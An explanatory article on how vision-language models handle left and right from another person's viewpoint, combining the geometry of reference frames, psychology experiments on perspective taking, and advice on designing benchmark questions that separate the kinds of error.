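# Testing whether vision-language models can take another viewer's spatial perspective before giving physical instructions

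## How left and right change with the viewer

People use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, for help with physical tasks. Suppose that someone stands at a kitchen counter with a phone filming them from the opposite side, and asks which way to reach for the salt. In the picture, the salt is to the right of the person. The correct answer is "to your left", because the person faces the camera and their left arm is on the right side of the picture. A model that answers with the direction as it appears in the picture would wrongly say "to your right".

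Phone assistants already share the user's view in some uses and face the user in others. Lanquist (2026), in *Here’s how to ask Gemini Live for help with anything you see*, suggests asking Gemini Live, Google's assistant for live conversation over a phone's camera, for step-by-step repair instructions. Someone who uses the rear camera looks roughly where the phone looks, so left in the picture is also their left. The same is true for most uses of Guided Vision, a Gemini Live feature that helps people find household objects, according to Android Authority's *Google’s Guided Vision turns Gemini Live into a real-world visual guide* (2026). But users can also switch to the selfie camera with a tap, according to a hands-on guide from Android Authority, and then the phone faces them. In exercise coaching, the camera has to see the learner's body, so it rarely shares the learner's view. *From 3D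 Pose to Prose* (2026) presents one such system, BioCoach, which coaches from streaming video.

An instruction is direction-sensitive if swapping left and right, or another pair of opposite directions, would make it wrong. Much physical guidance is direction-sensitive, including "reach to your left", "step back", "lift your right hand" and "turn the valve clockwise". "Pick up the salt" and "reach for the blue jar" are not.

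The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical vision-language model into a visual encoder that turns the image into a list of vectors, a language model that generates the answer, and a mechanism that makes the vectors available to the language model. Many encoders cut the image into a grid of small square patches, whose positions correspond to positions in the camera's view. The model therefore receives the camera's left and right but has to work out any other viewer's.

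### The camera frame and the person's frame

A frame of reference is a set of axes for describing where things are. The camera frame uses directions as they appear in the image. The person's frame uses directions based on the body and facing direction of a person in the scene, or of the person receiving the instruction. *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict with a picture of a man and a bag. "The bag is to the left of the man" is true in the camera frame and "the bag is to the right of the man" is true in his own, but a reader can't tell from either sentence which frame the writer meant.

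Other fields use different names for these frames, and the names conflict. *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) distinguishes absolute frames, such as north and south; relative frames, which depend on the viewer's position; and intrinsic frames, which belong to a person or object in the scene. In that scheme, the camera frame is relative and the person's frame is intrinsic. *Reference frames in spatial communication for navigation and sports*, a study of ultimate frisbee players, classifies "your left" as relative and reserves "intrinsic" for directions such as the way a clocktower faces. Wang and colleagues call the camera frame "egocentric" and the person's frame "allocentric".

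The heading difference is the angle between the direction the camera points and the direction the person faces. At 0°, both face the same way, with the camera looking over the person's shoulder or at their back. At 180°, they face in opposite directions, as in the kitchen example.

### The geometry from above

Seen from above, the problem is a small piece of plane geometry. Put the person at the origin, in the middle of the picture. The camera looks along +y, and its right is +x. Let φ be the angle through which the person has turned clockwise from the camera's heading. At φ = 90° they face the right edge of the picture, and at 180° they face the camera. Their facing direction is f = (sin φ, cos φ), and a further quarter turn clockwise gives their right-hand direction:

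r = (cos φ, −sin φ)

An object has an offset d = (a, b) from the person, where a is its distance toward the camera's right and b is how much farther it is from the camera than the person is. The product

d·r = a cos φ − b sin φ

measures how far the object lies toward the person's right. If it is positive, the object is on their right; if it is negative, on their left. If it is zero, the object is straight ahead of them or straight behind, and the question "left or right?" has no answer.

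Two objects might each be one unit to the right of the person from the camera's viewpoint, with one half a unit farther from the camera than the person and the other half a unit nearer.

| Person's turn φ | Right-hand direction r | Far object, d = (1, 0.5) | Near object, d = (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1, right | 1, right |
| 90° | (0, −1) | −0.5, left | 0.5, right |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | −1, left | −1, left |

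Both objects appear to the right of the person in the image at every angle. The answer from the camera's viewpoint is correct for both objects at 0° and wrong for both at 180°. At 90°, it is correct for the near object and wrong for the far one. Swapping left and right at 90° corrects the answer for the far object but makes it wrong for the near one. This is because the person is in profile, so the formula no longer includes horizontal position in the image. The answer depends instead on depth, which a single image shows only indirectly.

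A popular shortcut, the swap rule, exchanges left and right whenever a person faces the camera. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mirroring heuristic and contrasts it with a general ability to take perspectives. The rule is always correct when the person faces the camera at exactly 180°, because r = (−1, 0) reverses the camera's answer for every object. *VoLo* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, includes the rule in a prompt for a camera that looks at the robot from the front, where image-left is robot-right. A phone leaned against a fruit bowl may be at another angle, where the rule can fail.

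Between 0° and 180°, the angle at which left and right swap depends on the object's position. As the person turns clockwise from 0°, the far object passes from their right to their left at about 63°, and the near object at about 117°. If objects are spread evenly around the person, left and right are the same for the camera and the person for a fraction 1 − h/180 of them, where h is the heading difference in degrees. That is 75% at 45°, 50% at 90° and none at 180°. A model that kept left and right for people facing away from the camera and swapped them for people facing it would be correct for every object at 0° and 180°, for 75% of objects at 45° and 135°, and for about half near 90°. Testing only at 0° and 180° would not reveal these errors.

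A model needs to know the direction of the heading difference as well as its size. A person who faces the left edge of the picture also has a heading difference of 90°, but r is then (0, 1), so the two objects change sides, with the far one on the person's right and the near one on their left.

Wang and colleagues do the same calculation in three dimensions. They take the cross product of the person's downward and forward axes to get the rightward axis, subtract the person's position from each object's position, and express the difference along the person's axes. When the camera and the person are both upright, the left-right component of the result is the formula above.

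### Rotation and reflection

A person facing the camera has made a half turn relative to it, which reverses two axes. The person's right is on the camera's left, and the space behind them is farther from the camera, not nearer as it would be if they faced the same way as the camera. The *VoLo* prompt lists both reversals. A mirror image is different because an ordinary wall mirror reverses only the axis perpendicular to the glass.

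Rotations and reflections both preserve distances within a shape, but only reflections reverse its handedness. In the plane, the matrix with rows r and f converts camera directions into the person's directions. Its determinant is cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 for every angle φ, while a reflection has determinant −1, so no value of φ makes the matrix a reflection.

In his 1893 lecture *The Molecular Tactics of a Crystal*, Kelvin called a figure chiral if its image in a plane mirror "cannot be brought to coincide with itself". Goriely (2025), in *The Shape of Hands*, specifies that the figure may be slid and turned in any combination, but not reflected. A left glove is chiral because no such movement makes it match a right glove.

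Letters show the difference on a flat surface. A "p" on a table looks like a "d" to someone reading it from the opposite side, because they see it rotated by a half turn. A mirror turns the "p" into a "q", which no position around the table can do while the letter lies flat. Lifting the letter and turning it over would also make it a "q", because a flat figure loses its chirality once it can move through a third dimension, as Goriely explains.

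The distinction matters in practice because mirrored video reflects the image, which makes the swap rule wrong at 180°, where it is otherwise exact. The reflection is hard to detect from the person's outline. Goriely notes that many animals, including humans, have nearly mirror-symmetric bodies, so a reflected picture of a person is still a plausible picture of a person. Hands are chiral, but a reflected left hand looks like an ordinary right hand.

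### Two levels of perspective taking

Psychologists divide human perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 means judging whether another person can see something. Level 2 means judging how something looks to another person, or whether it is on their left or right. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a "6" that looks like a "9" from across the table.

Surtees and colleagues trace the distinction to research on young children by the psychologist John Flavell and others. A three-year-old shown a card with a cat on the near side and a dog on the far side can report that the adult opposite sees the dog. But when a picture of a turtle lies flat between them, the right way up for the child, the child cannot report that the adult sees it upside down.

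Those experiments concern what another person sees, whereas left and right depend on position and don't require eyesight. Surtees and colleagues point out that a book can be to the front and left of someone who is blind, or of a chair. In the kitchen, "to your left" stays correct if the cook's eyes are shut. *Individual Differences in Spatial Orientation Modulate Perspective Taking in Listeners* separates visual from spatial perspective taking and notes that some researchers recognise two levels of each. Everyday requests often draw on both kinds, as in Prunty and colleagues' example, "Can you pass me the jar on the left?" The listener has to rule out any jar the speaker cannot see and, if the speaker stands opposite, look to the listener's own right.

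Prunty and colleagues group front and behind with Level 1, and left and right with Level 2. This fits how people perform, since left-right judgements become harder as the heading difference grows, while front-behind judgements do not. The geometry does not explain the difference, because the sign of d·f gives front or behind and the sign of d·r gives left or right, with the same amount of arithmetic. A likely reason is that the face and feet mark a person's front, so an observer can follow the line of sight, but nothing as visible marks the right side of a nearly symmetric body.

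### What a correct instruction needs

To guide the cook's hand to the salt, a model has to find the cook, determine which way they face, work out the salt's direction from their point of view, and phrase the instruction so that they interpret it from that point of view. An error at any of these steps can make the cook reach the wrong way.

The model must identify which person's left and right to use. *When Left Is Right?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two people facing each other with a cup between them. The cup is on one person's left and the other's right. Whose left is meant depends on who asked, not on anything in the image. The model must also locate the object relative to that person, in depth as well as across the picture.

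The facing direction may come from the person's appearance or from the words of the question. Wang and colleagues estimate head pose when the person is in view. For a description such as "standing at the table facing the door", they draw a line from the table to the door. Head pose is convenient, but someone who glances over a shoulder has not turned their hips, so "step left" could mean left of the head or left of the hips. An error of a few degrees doesn't change the answer for most objects, but it can reverse left and right for those close to the line straight ahead.

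The formula covers the step of computing the direction, and a test can isolate that step. In one set of questions, Prunty and colleagues show a person from above with a number or letter on the floor. Control questions ask which side of the image the symbol is on and which side of the image the person is facing. Only the test questions ask whether the symbol is on the person's left or right. A single left-or-right question cannot test these abilities separately, and two mistakes can cancel out. For example, a model could mistake a person facing the camera for one facing away, swap left and right anyway, and give the correct answer.

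An instruction can be ambiguous even when its direction is correct. According to *Reference frame selection in dialog*, "The book is to the left of the chair" can mean the chair's own left or the left as the speaker sees it. *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space*, a paper on an Australian language community, gives the example of a listener who is told that the left glass holds wine and the right one poison, and who would want to know where the speaker was standing. In the kitchen, a bare "left" could mean the cook's left or the left of the screen the cook is watching, so "your left" is better.

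Robot engineers can define "left" and "right" in the prompt. The prompt in *MotorMind* (2026), a paper on controlling robots with general vision-language models, specifies that the two words in a task description refer to the image from a fixed outside camera. It also states that a target on image-right does not necessarily call for the action "right". A cook following a model's spoken or written instructions has not seen any such definition. The *VoLo* prompt uses a method that would also work for people, which is to avoid direction words in the output and identify an object by its colour, its type or what it is beside. "The salt is next to the kettle" is correct from every side of the counter. This method does not help when the instruction is to step sideways or lift one hand, because the instruction has to specify a direction.

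## What experiments on people measure

Researchers now test vision-language models with adapted versions of several psychology experiments on how people cope with rotation, reflection and other viewpoints. These experiments measure different abilities, though they look alike because most of them vary an angle. Adults make few errors in most of the experiments, so psychologists rely mainly on response times.

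### Same shape or mirror image

Mental rotation means imagining an object turned to another orientation, usually to compare it with a second object. *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) introduced the idea with an experiment in which eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed a rigid arm of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, at orientations that differed by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. In the other half, one object was the mirror image of the other, usually at a different orientation too. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as fast as they could while keeping errors to a minimum.

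The eight participants were wrong on 3.2% of trials. For "same" pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°, depending on the person. The average slope corresponds to a turn of roughly 60° per second. The slope was almost the same for turns in the plane of the page and turns in depth, even though a turn in depth changes the drawing much more. All eight participants reported that they had imagined one object turning until it matched the other.

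Using mirror images as the "different" objects kept participants from taking a shortcut. If the objects had differed in the length of an arm, for example, participants could have looked for the longer arm without imagining any rotation. A shape and its mirror image have the same arm lengths, bends and number of cubes, so participants had to judge chirality. Shepard and Metzler also avoided symmetric shapes, because a shape with mirror symmetry is identical to its reflection and "same or mirror image?" would have had no correct answer.

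No rotation can make the two objects in a "different" pair match, so these pairs have no angle to plot. Participants took 3.8 seconds on average to respond to them, nearly a second longer than for "same" pairs. They typically said they lined up one end of the two objects and then noticed that the other ends did not match.

Psychologists have disagreed about whether the straight line shows that people turn a mental image. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, Just and Carpenter tracked participants' eyes and proposed instead that a larger angle requires more glances back and forth between the two pictures. Cooper and Shepard avoided this problem by showing only one picture, a tilted letter that was either normal or backward. Response time still rose with the tilt, although less neatly. The effect also occurs in people blind from birth, who presumably imagine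 how a shape feels.

Even if people do imagine a rotation, it need not be smooth. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in virtual reality and let participants turn one of the objects with a thumbstick. The object vanished while it turned, so participants could not watch until it matched. Response times rose with the angle as usual, but participants typically made a single large turn, averaging 73°, stopped within about 45° of alignment, and answered. People may do something different without a thumbstick, but the result shows that a few large turns can produce a steady rise in average response time.

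### Left hand or right hand

In the hand-laterality task, a participant sees a picture of one hand and decides whether it is a left or a right hand. There is no second picture to compare it with, so the participant has to know what distinguishes a left hand from a right one. The participant has to notice both where the thumb is and which side of the hand is visible, because the back of a right hand has the same outline as the palm of a left hand.

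Adults are good at this, but not perfect. In a brain-imaging experiment, *Supplementary motor area is deactivated during mental rotation tasks with biomechanical constraints*, average response time rose from 1.5 seconds for upright hands to 2.0 seconds for upside-down ones. Accuracy fell from 98% to 96%, which could have been chance. Accuracy fell further in *Location-Specific Disruption of the Body Schema in Chronic Low Back Pain*, from 98% at 40° to 86% at 160°, and response time nearly doubled. That sample combined back-pain patients with a comparison group that performed about equally well.

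Many researchers think that people solve the task by imagining their own hand moving into the pictured position. The main evidence is that people do better when the pictured position is easier for their own joints to reach. *The influence of hand depiction types on behavioural patterns in laterality judgments* explains that people respond faster and more accurately to hands turned toward the midline of the body than to hands turned away from it, and that turning a real hand toward the midline is easier.

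That pattern holds for group averages but is much less consistent in individuals. In *Performing the hand laterality judgement task does not necessarily require motor imagery*, Mibu, Kan and colleagues (2020) looked for two signs in each of the 27 adults they analysed: response times that rose with the angle, and slower responses to the awkward turns. For pictures of palms, where the group was clearly slower for awkward turns, at most 30% of participants showed both signs. A more lenient statistical threshold raised this to 48%. Some of the others may have imagined moving their hands, but the number of trials was too limited to show it clearly. But Mibu and colleagues also cite a patient born without upper limbs who was slower for the awkward turns, so the effect does not depend on having hands.

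Even in people, the response-time slope doesn't show which method someone used. They could turn the picture in their mind, imagine moving their own hand, or compare a few features, and produce similar average response times.

### Another person's viewpoint

The best-known early test of perspective taking is the three mountains task, in which the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to judge how a model of three mountains looked to an experimenter. Piaget described young children as egocentric, meaning they don't yet understand that others see things differently. In tests of vision-language models, an egocentric error is an answer correct in the camera frame but wrong in the person's frame. In experiments on people, the participant's own view replaces the camera frame.

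A view of three mountains changes in several ways at once, since from another side some mountains hide others and left and right can change. More recent tasks use one object and one question at a time. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *Similarities and differences in visual and spatial perspective-taking processes*, showed 64 students pictures of a human figure sitting in a room, next to a cube with a 4, 6, 7 or 9 on it. The heading difference between the camera and the figure was 0°, 60°, 120° or 180°. Each student answered only one kind of question, over 256 trials:

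- whether the figure could see the numeral
- whether the numeral was in front of the figure or behind it
- which number the figure saw, for example a 6 or a 9
- whether the numeral was to the figure's left or right

Response time rose with the heading difference for the last two questions but not for the first two. A second experiment, in which 32 students each made one type of Level 1 judgement and one type of Level 2 judgement, gave the same result. A larger heading difference therefore slowed Level 2 judgements, whether they concerned what the figure saw or where an object was. Left-right judgements were also slower than 6-or-9 judgements. Surtees and colleagues suggest this is probably because people who have imagined themselves in the figure's place still have to work out which side is left, which is already hard from their own position.

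In its paper on embodied self-rotation, the same group tested 40 students on similar pictures and published error rates for each angle. In the left-right pictures, the numeral was always in front of the figure and 45° to one side, so it is possible to calculate how often two shortcuts would fail on them.

| Heading difference | Errors by people | Errors if always answering in the camera frame | Errors under the swap rule |
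|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60° | 3.6% | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 4.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 180° | 7.3% | 100% | 0% |

The students as a group clearly used neither shortcut, because either one would have made them wrong on half of the pictures at 60° and 120°. For the 6-or-9 question, Surtees and colleagues considered a rule similar to the swap rule, "if he faces me, he sees a different number", and concluded that few participants relied on it.

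Left-right response times also do not rise evenly with the angle between the two viewpoints. Times at 0° and 60° did not differ reliably, and the largest increase came between 60° and 120°. This fits a general observation in *Spatial–numerical associations in the presence of an avatar*, that taking another viewpoint becomes harder once the angle is large enough. A test that stopped at 60° could miss most of the difficulty.

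### Turning the object or turning oneself

You can picture the kitchen from the cook's side by imagining that you walk around the counter to where the cook stands, or by staying put and imagining the whole kitchen turning until the cook faces the same way as you. The two methods are geometrically equivalent and both give the correct answer, but they seem to be different mental processes.

Kessler and Thomson developed a method for testing whether people imagine moving their own bodies to take another viewpoint. They turned participants' bodies while keeping their heads still, so that the picture looked the same in every posture. Posture should then affect the answers only if people imagine moving. Surtees and colleagues used the method with 32 students, who kept their chins on a rest and turned their bodies about 60° to the left or right. When the student's body and the figure were turned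 in the same direction, students made errors on 3.7% of left-right trials at a heading difference of 120° and 2.6% at 150°, compared with 7.0% and 6.0% when they were turned in opposite directions. Responses were also slower when the directions were opposite. Posture had a weaker effect on 6-or-9 judgements, and an earlier experiment by the same group had found only a trend for left-right judgements.

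People may not need to be free to move to take another viewpoint, though. In *Is implicit Level-2 visual perspective-taking embodied?* (Ward, Ganis and colleagues, 2022), participants judged whether rotated letters were normal or mirrored while another person sat to one side. That person's viewpoint influenced participants' judgements even when a chinrest restricted their movement. Nobody had asked the participants to take the other person's perspective, so they may have used a different process from the students who made deliberate left-right judgements.

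Other evidence comes from comparing scores on different tests. Hegarty and Waller found a double dissociation between mental rotation and perspective taking, according to *11PLUS-BENCH* (2025), which tests models on puzzles from spatial aptitude tests for children aged 11 and over. This means that either ability can vary without a matching change in the other, so neither is just an easier version of the other.

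Perspective taking also has separable parts. Surtees and colleagues describe an experiment by Michelon and Zacks in which participants judged either whether a doll could see an object or whether the object was to the doll's left or right. Response times for judging visibility depended on the distance from the doll to the object, as if people were tracing a line of sight. Response times for left-right judgments depended mainly on the angle between the participant and the doll. In the dissertation *Processes and Representations Supporting Visuospatial Perspective Taking*, Yu (2013) compared individuals and found that the relationships between the components of spatial perspective taking changed with the task.

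A good score on rotated cube shapes is therefore weak evidence that someone can give correct directions. The tasks also require different skills, so a model could pass either test and fail the other. Matching two cube shapes requires telling a shape from its mirror image, whereas deciding which side of the cook the salt is on requires finding the cook and working out which way they face.

### Following and giving directions

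People can know what another person sees and still not use that knowledge. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tested this with the director task in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*. A participant and a "director", who secretly worked for the experimenters, sat on opposite sides of a grid of 16 slots. The director told the participant which objects to move. Some slots had a barrier on the director's side, so only the participant could see what was in them.

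In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles, the smallest of which was in a slot the director couldn't see into. When the director asked for "the small candle", the correct choice was therefore the smaller of the two candles that the director could see. In the matching control arrangement, a toy monkey replaced the hidden candle, so the correct candle was also the smallest one the participant could see.

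In the first experiment, 20 adults reached for the hidden object on 23% of test trials, and on most of those they picked it up and moved it. They never did so on control trials. Even when they chose correctly, the typical delay before they settled on the correct object was longer in test trials (2.8 seconds) than in control trials (2.1 seconds). In a second experiment, 40 adults helped hide the objects and still reached for them on 20% of test trials.

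These errors are much more frequent than those in the figure tasks, although judging what the director could see is only a Level 1 question. One difference is that the experimenters never asked participants about the director's view, which they had to remember while doing something else. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argue that even adults do not reliably use their understanding of other minds to interpret what people do. But part of the difficulty may have little to do with other minds, because the hidden candle fits the words best from where the participant sits, and an attractive choice is hard to ignore. However, in later versions of the task, adults who only followed an arbitrary rule about which objects to ignore made fewer errors than those who had to consider a director's view.

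The critical instructions in these experiments depended on which objects the director could see, not on whose left or right was meant. Left and right mattered only for making the director seem like an ordinary participant. The experimenters gave the director mirror-image photographs of the goal arrangement, which provided an excuse for occasional left-right mistakes.

The director task tests how people follow instructions. Someone who gives instructions also has to choose a frame of reference, a choice the experimenter usually makes in comprehension tests. A question such as "is the numeral on his left or his right?" specifies whose left and right to use, while a request such as "Tell her where the salt is" leaves that choice to the speaker. Surtees and colleagues report that when Tversky and Hard asked adults to describe where an object was, without mentioning anyone's perspective, some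 described it as being to the left or right of a person in the scene. So people sometimes use another person's frame without being asked.

Choosing a frame of reference takes effort. Surtees and colleagues cite experiments in which adults choosing spatial words activated several frames and then had to suppress the ones they did not want. The choice also depends on culture. Speakers in some communities prefer to use fixed features of the landscape as reference points and would ask for the cup nearer the river, which avoids the conflict between two people's left and right.

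Comprehension questions therefore test only part of what a model needs to give instructions. A model could correctly answer every question that includes "from her point of view" and still use the camera frame when a user asks where to reach. A test of giving directions has to leave the frame unspecified, then check both whether the direction is correct and whose point of view the listener would assume it uses.

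### What carries over to models

Much of the design of these experiments also works for testing models. With the toy monkey as a matched control, the two arrangements differed only in the hidden object, so Keysar and colleagues could attribute the extra errors to the conflict between the two views rather than to the crowded grid or an unclear instruction. Varying the angle in steps exposes shortcuts that work at 0° and 180°. Mirror-image distractors differ from the target only in chirality, which makes them useful for testing hands and reflected pictures, but they aren't needed for the kitchen question.

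Interpreting a model's score also requires a human score on the same items. In *11PLUS-BENCH*, three people answered 402 of the puzzles and scored 72%, 85% and 87%. On 46 of the puzzles, at most one of the three was correct. Some of those may be hard and others badly drawn or wrongly marked, but either way, treating 100% as the human level would be misleading. Three people are too few to show how much scores vary between people.

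Published human averages can overstate how well people do. Surtees and colleagues excluded three participants who did no better than chance, all of them from the left-right group, and Khazoum and colleagues excluded four of 19 for atypical behaviour. Such exclusions are reasonable in a study of how people do a task they have understood, but they are a problem when the average becomes a standard for models, because nobody removes a model's results for misunderstanding the question. Surtees and colleagues also gave each student 16 practice trials, so a fair comparison might give the model some worked examples.

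Researchers can assume that most people will recognise a numeral or see which way a figure faces. But in pilot tests by Prunty and colleagues, models struggled to tell where a figure seen from above was looking, so the researchers added an arrow to show the direction. The arrow made the test a better measure of perspective taking, but it also made the pictures easier than the ones people had seen, so the models' results can't be compared directly with the older human results.

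Response time, the main measure in most of these experiments, has no direct equivalent in a model. How long a model takes depends on the hardware, how busy the servers are and how much text it generates. *11PLUS-BENCH* instead counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Puzzles that needed more complex reasoning took people longer and led models to write more. People also tended to be quicker on the puzzles that more of them answered correctly (the correlation between response time and accuracy was −0.28). But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, output length had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02).

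That leaves a model's accuracy at different angles, which cannot replace the response-time line. The human line comes from correct answers, given by people who were right nearly every time, and even then it does not show which method they used. Khazoum and colleagues know that their computational model rotates objects because they built a rotation step into it and tested what happened when they removed components. There is no similar basis for assuming that a vision-language model rotates objects.

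A steady fall in accuracy as the heading difference between the camera and a person grows can be a sign that a model is not taking the person's viewpoint. If objects were spread evenly around the person, a model that always answered in the camera frame would show a linear decline in accuracy without performing any rotation.

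## Writing questions with a certain answer and informative wrong answers

A question about left and right can test perspective taking only if it has one correct answer. When a cook faces the camera, "Is the cup on the left?" has two correct answers, because a cup on the left of the picture is on the cook's right. A model that answers "yes" may have failed to take the cook's viewpoint, or it may have interpreted the question as about the picture.

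### Naming the frame

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests which frame of reference models assume when a question doesn't specify one. The main part of the test, COMFORT, uses computer-generated scenes with a basketball, a woman, and an object that has a clear front, such as a car. The woman faces the right edge of the picture, and the car faces the left or right edge. The ball circles the car in steps of 10°, which gives 36 pictures, and the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" The researchers compared the model's probability of answering "yes" at each position with the curves expected for the camera's, the car's and the woman's frames of reference.

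Six of the nine models gave answers that fit the camera frame best, and the other three had no clear preference. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers about "right" were off by 24 points out of 100 when measured against the camera frame, compared with 57 for the car's frame and 62 for the woman's. Its answers about "behind" fit all three frames about equally well, so its preference for the camera frame was much stronger for left and right.

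English speakers usually use the camera frame by default, and Lee and colleagues suspect that models learned to do the same from captions by people looking at pictures on a screen. This default is a mistake only when the question names another frame. GPT-4o was correct 78% of the time when told to answer from the camera's viewpoint, but 53% from the car's and 49% from the woman's. The other models were also close to 50% outside the camera frame.

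A model can score about 50% by guessing or by ignoring the instruction and answering in the camera frame. The car and the woman always have a heading difference of 90°, and at that angle camera-frame answers are right at exactly 18 of the ball's 36 positions. Accuracy alone therefore cannot separate guessing from egocentric errors in these scenes. A model that says "yes" to everything also scores close to 50%, at 47.2%. Three of the nine models scored exactly 47.2% even when told to use the camera's viewpoint.

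*Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) found the same default in a more recent model, RoboBrain2.5, which tends to use the camera frame when pointing to a place in a picture. The report's example is a request to point to the empty space to the right of a chair. The camera's right and the chair's own right can be different parts of the room.

Models also rarely tell the user which frame they are using. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked five models open questions like "Where is the refrigerator?" Depending on the model, 94.6% to 100% of the replies did not name a frame. Of the replies that did name one, 50% to 100% were correct. But the percentages fit a set of 405 questions. If that was the number asked, no model would have named a frame more than 22 times, and the 100% accuracy would come from a single reply.

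In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a simulated robot instructions such as "Find the plant right of the sofa" and counted a trial as successful only if the robot used the sofa's own right. With an unmodified Qwen 2.5-VL model, the robot failed all ten trials with a sofa that faced it and succeeded in all ten with a wheelchair that faced away. When the instruction included "from your perspective", which made the camera's right the correct one, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials with the sofa. A model that defaults to the camera's frame would produce this pattern, but in the failed trials the robot may have followed the other reasonable meaning of an ambiguous instruction.

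A test of perspective taking should therefore name the frame, as in "From the cook's point of view, is the salt on the left or the right?" A separate test can leave the frame open to find out which one a model uses, but it should not mark an answer wrong for using either frame.

Translating a question can change its answer. According to Lee and colleagues, English speakers use their own left and right to describe where something is relative to a ball, which has no front. Tamil speakers tend to rotate their frame by 180°, so the ball's "left" is on the speaker's right. GPT-4o followed the English convention in Tamil too. Questions about a person's own left avoid this problem because a person has a front, but questions about balls and jars may need a new answer key for each language.

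### Flipping the picture or turning the person

Even when the frame of reference is clear, one correct answer does not show how the model reached it. It helps to use a matched set of pictures that differ in only one or two known ways. Flipping the picture left to right and turning the person 180° on the spot, for example, both reverse the correct answer, but only turning the person exposes egocentric errors.

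In a top-down view of the kitchen, an object at offset (a, b) is on the person's right if a cos φ − b sin φ is positive and on their left if it is negative, where φ is the angle the person is turned from the camera's heading. The answer in the camera frame depends only on the sign of a.

Flipping the picture changes a to −a and φ to −φ, and leaves b as it was. The expression becomes

−a cos φ + b sin φ = −(a cos φ − b sin φ)

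so the correct answer reverses. The camera-frame answer reverses too, because a has changed sign. A model that always answers in the camera frame will therefore change its answer exactly when it should. If it was right about the original picture, it will be right about the flipped one, and if it was wrong, it will be wrong again.

Turning the person around adds 180° to φ, which changes the sign of both the cosine and the sine. The correct answer reverses, but a is unchanged, so the camera-frame answer stays the same. A model that answers in the camera frame will therefore get exactly one of the two pictures wrong, unless the object is directly in front of or behind the person.

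The two changes together give four pictures. In this example, the cook starts with their back to the camera and the salt is on the right of the picture.

| Picture | Correct answer | Answer in the camera frame | Always answering "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | left |
| Flipped | left | left | left |
| Cook turned | left | right | left |
| Cook turned, then flipped | right | left | left |

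With only the original and the turned cook, a model that prefers the word "left" and a model that uses the camera frame would each score one out of two. When the flipped pictures are added, each scores two out of four, but on different pictures, so the results show which shortcut is more likely.

Strict scoring gives credit for the set only if all four answers are correct. Both shortcuts then score zero, and random guessing passes one set in 16 on average. The swap rule would still pass this set, because the cook faces either directly away from the camera or directly toward it.

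Flipping a photograph also reverses any writing in it, so a model might detect something odd. When the cook faces directly toward or away from the camera, test writers can avoid this by rebuilding the scene with the salt on the other side.

A third kind of matched pair needs only one picture. The tester asks which side of the cook the salt is on from the camera's point of view, then from the cook's. If the cook faces the camera, a model that gives the same answer to both questions has ignored the change in viewpoint.

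### Giving each mistake its own answer

When the only options are left and right, every kind of mistake leads to the same wrong answer. With more options, different mistakes can lead to different answers. Suppose that the cook faces the right edge of the picture and the salt is straight ahead of them. The four possible answers then separate several mistakes:

- "in front" is correct
- "right" is the answer in the camera frame
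- "left" comes from swapping the camera's left and right
- "behind" comes from thinking that the cook faces the left edge

FlipSet, the test presented in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, applies this idea to what another viewer sees. Each picture shows a toy monkey on the opposite side of a card printed with a short string. The question is "What does the monkey see on the card?" If the string reads "81" from the camera's side, the options are "18", which the researchers count as correct; "81", the egocentric option; "78", which looks similar to the correct answer; and "87", which they call random.

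The test has 28 items, from single letters to strings such as "W819", which becomes "618M" after a half turn. Each item appears with its options in 12 orders, so every model answers 336 questions. The researchers tested 103 publicly available models with up to 90 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model families they list do not include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so the results do not show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

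| Answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 8.96% |
| Egocentric | 75.88% |
| Similar-looking | 8.29% |
| Random option | 5.30% |
| No valid answer | 1.57% |

Guessing would give 25% correct answers. The best model scored 33.9%, but 91.3% of the models scored below 25%. Scores far below chance are more informative than scores near chance, because they mean something consistently drew the models to a wrong option. The breakdown shows that this option was the string visible in the picture.

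The abstract of *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* describes egocentric answers as roughly three-quarters of errors, but in the breakdown, 75.88% is their share of all answers, including correct ones. They made up about 83% of the wrong answers.

A wrong answer can show which part of the task a model missed. For a card with "nod" on it, the options are "pou", "uop", "don" and "nod". Turning the whole string by 180° gives "pou", the correct answer. Turning each letter but keeping the order gives "uop", and reversing the order without turning the letters gives "don". OpenFlamingo-9B turned all three letters correctly in its written reasoning and then chose "uop". A right-or-wrong score would not show that it had done half of the task.

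The order of the options also affects what the errors mean. The researchers intended each type of answer to appear equally often in every position, but the 12 orders they list do this only for the correct and similar-looking answers. The egocentric option comes first in six orders and never comes last. A model that always chose the first option would therefore score 25% correct and 50% egocentric, which are exactly the scores of two models, Falcon and OmniLMM. A preference for the first option would produce at most 50% egocentric answers, so it cannot explain the overall result, but it could inflate the egocentric share for some models. Using all 24 possible orders would remove the problem.

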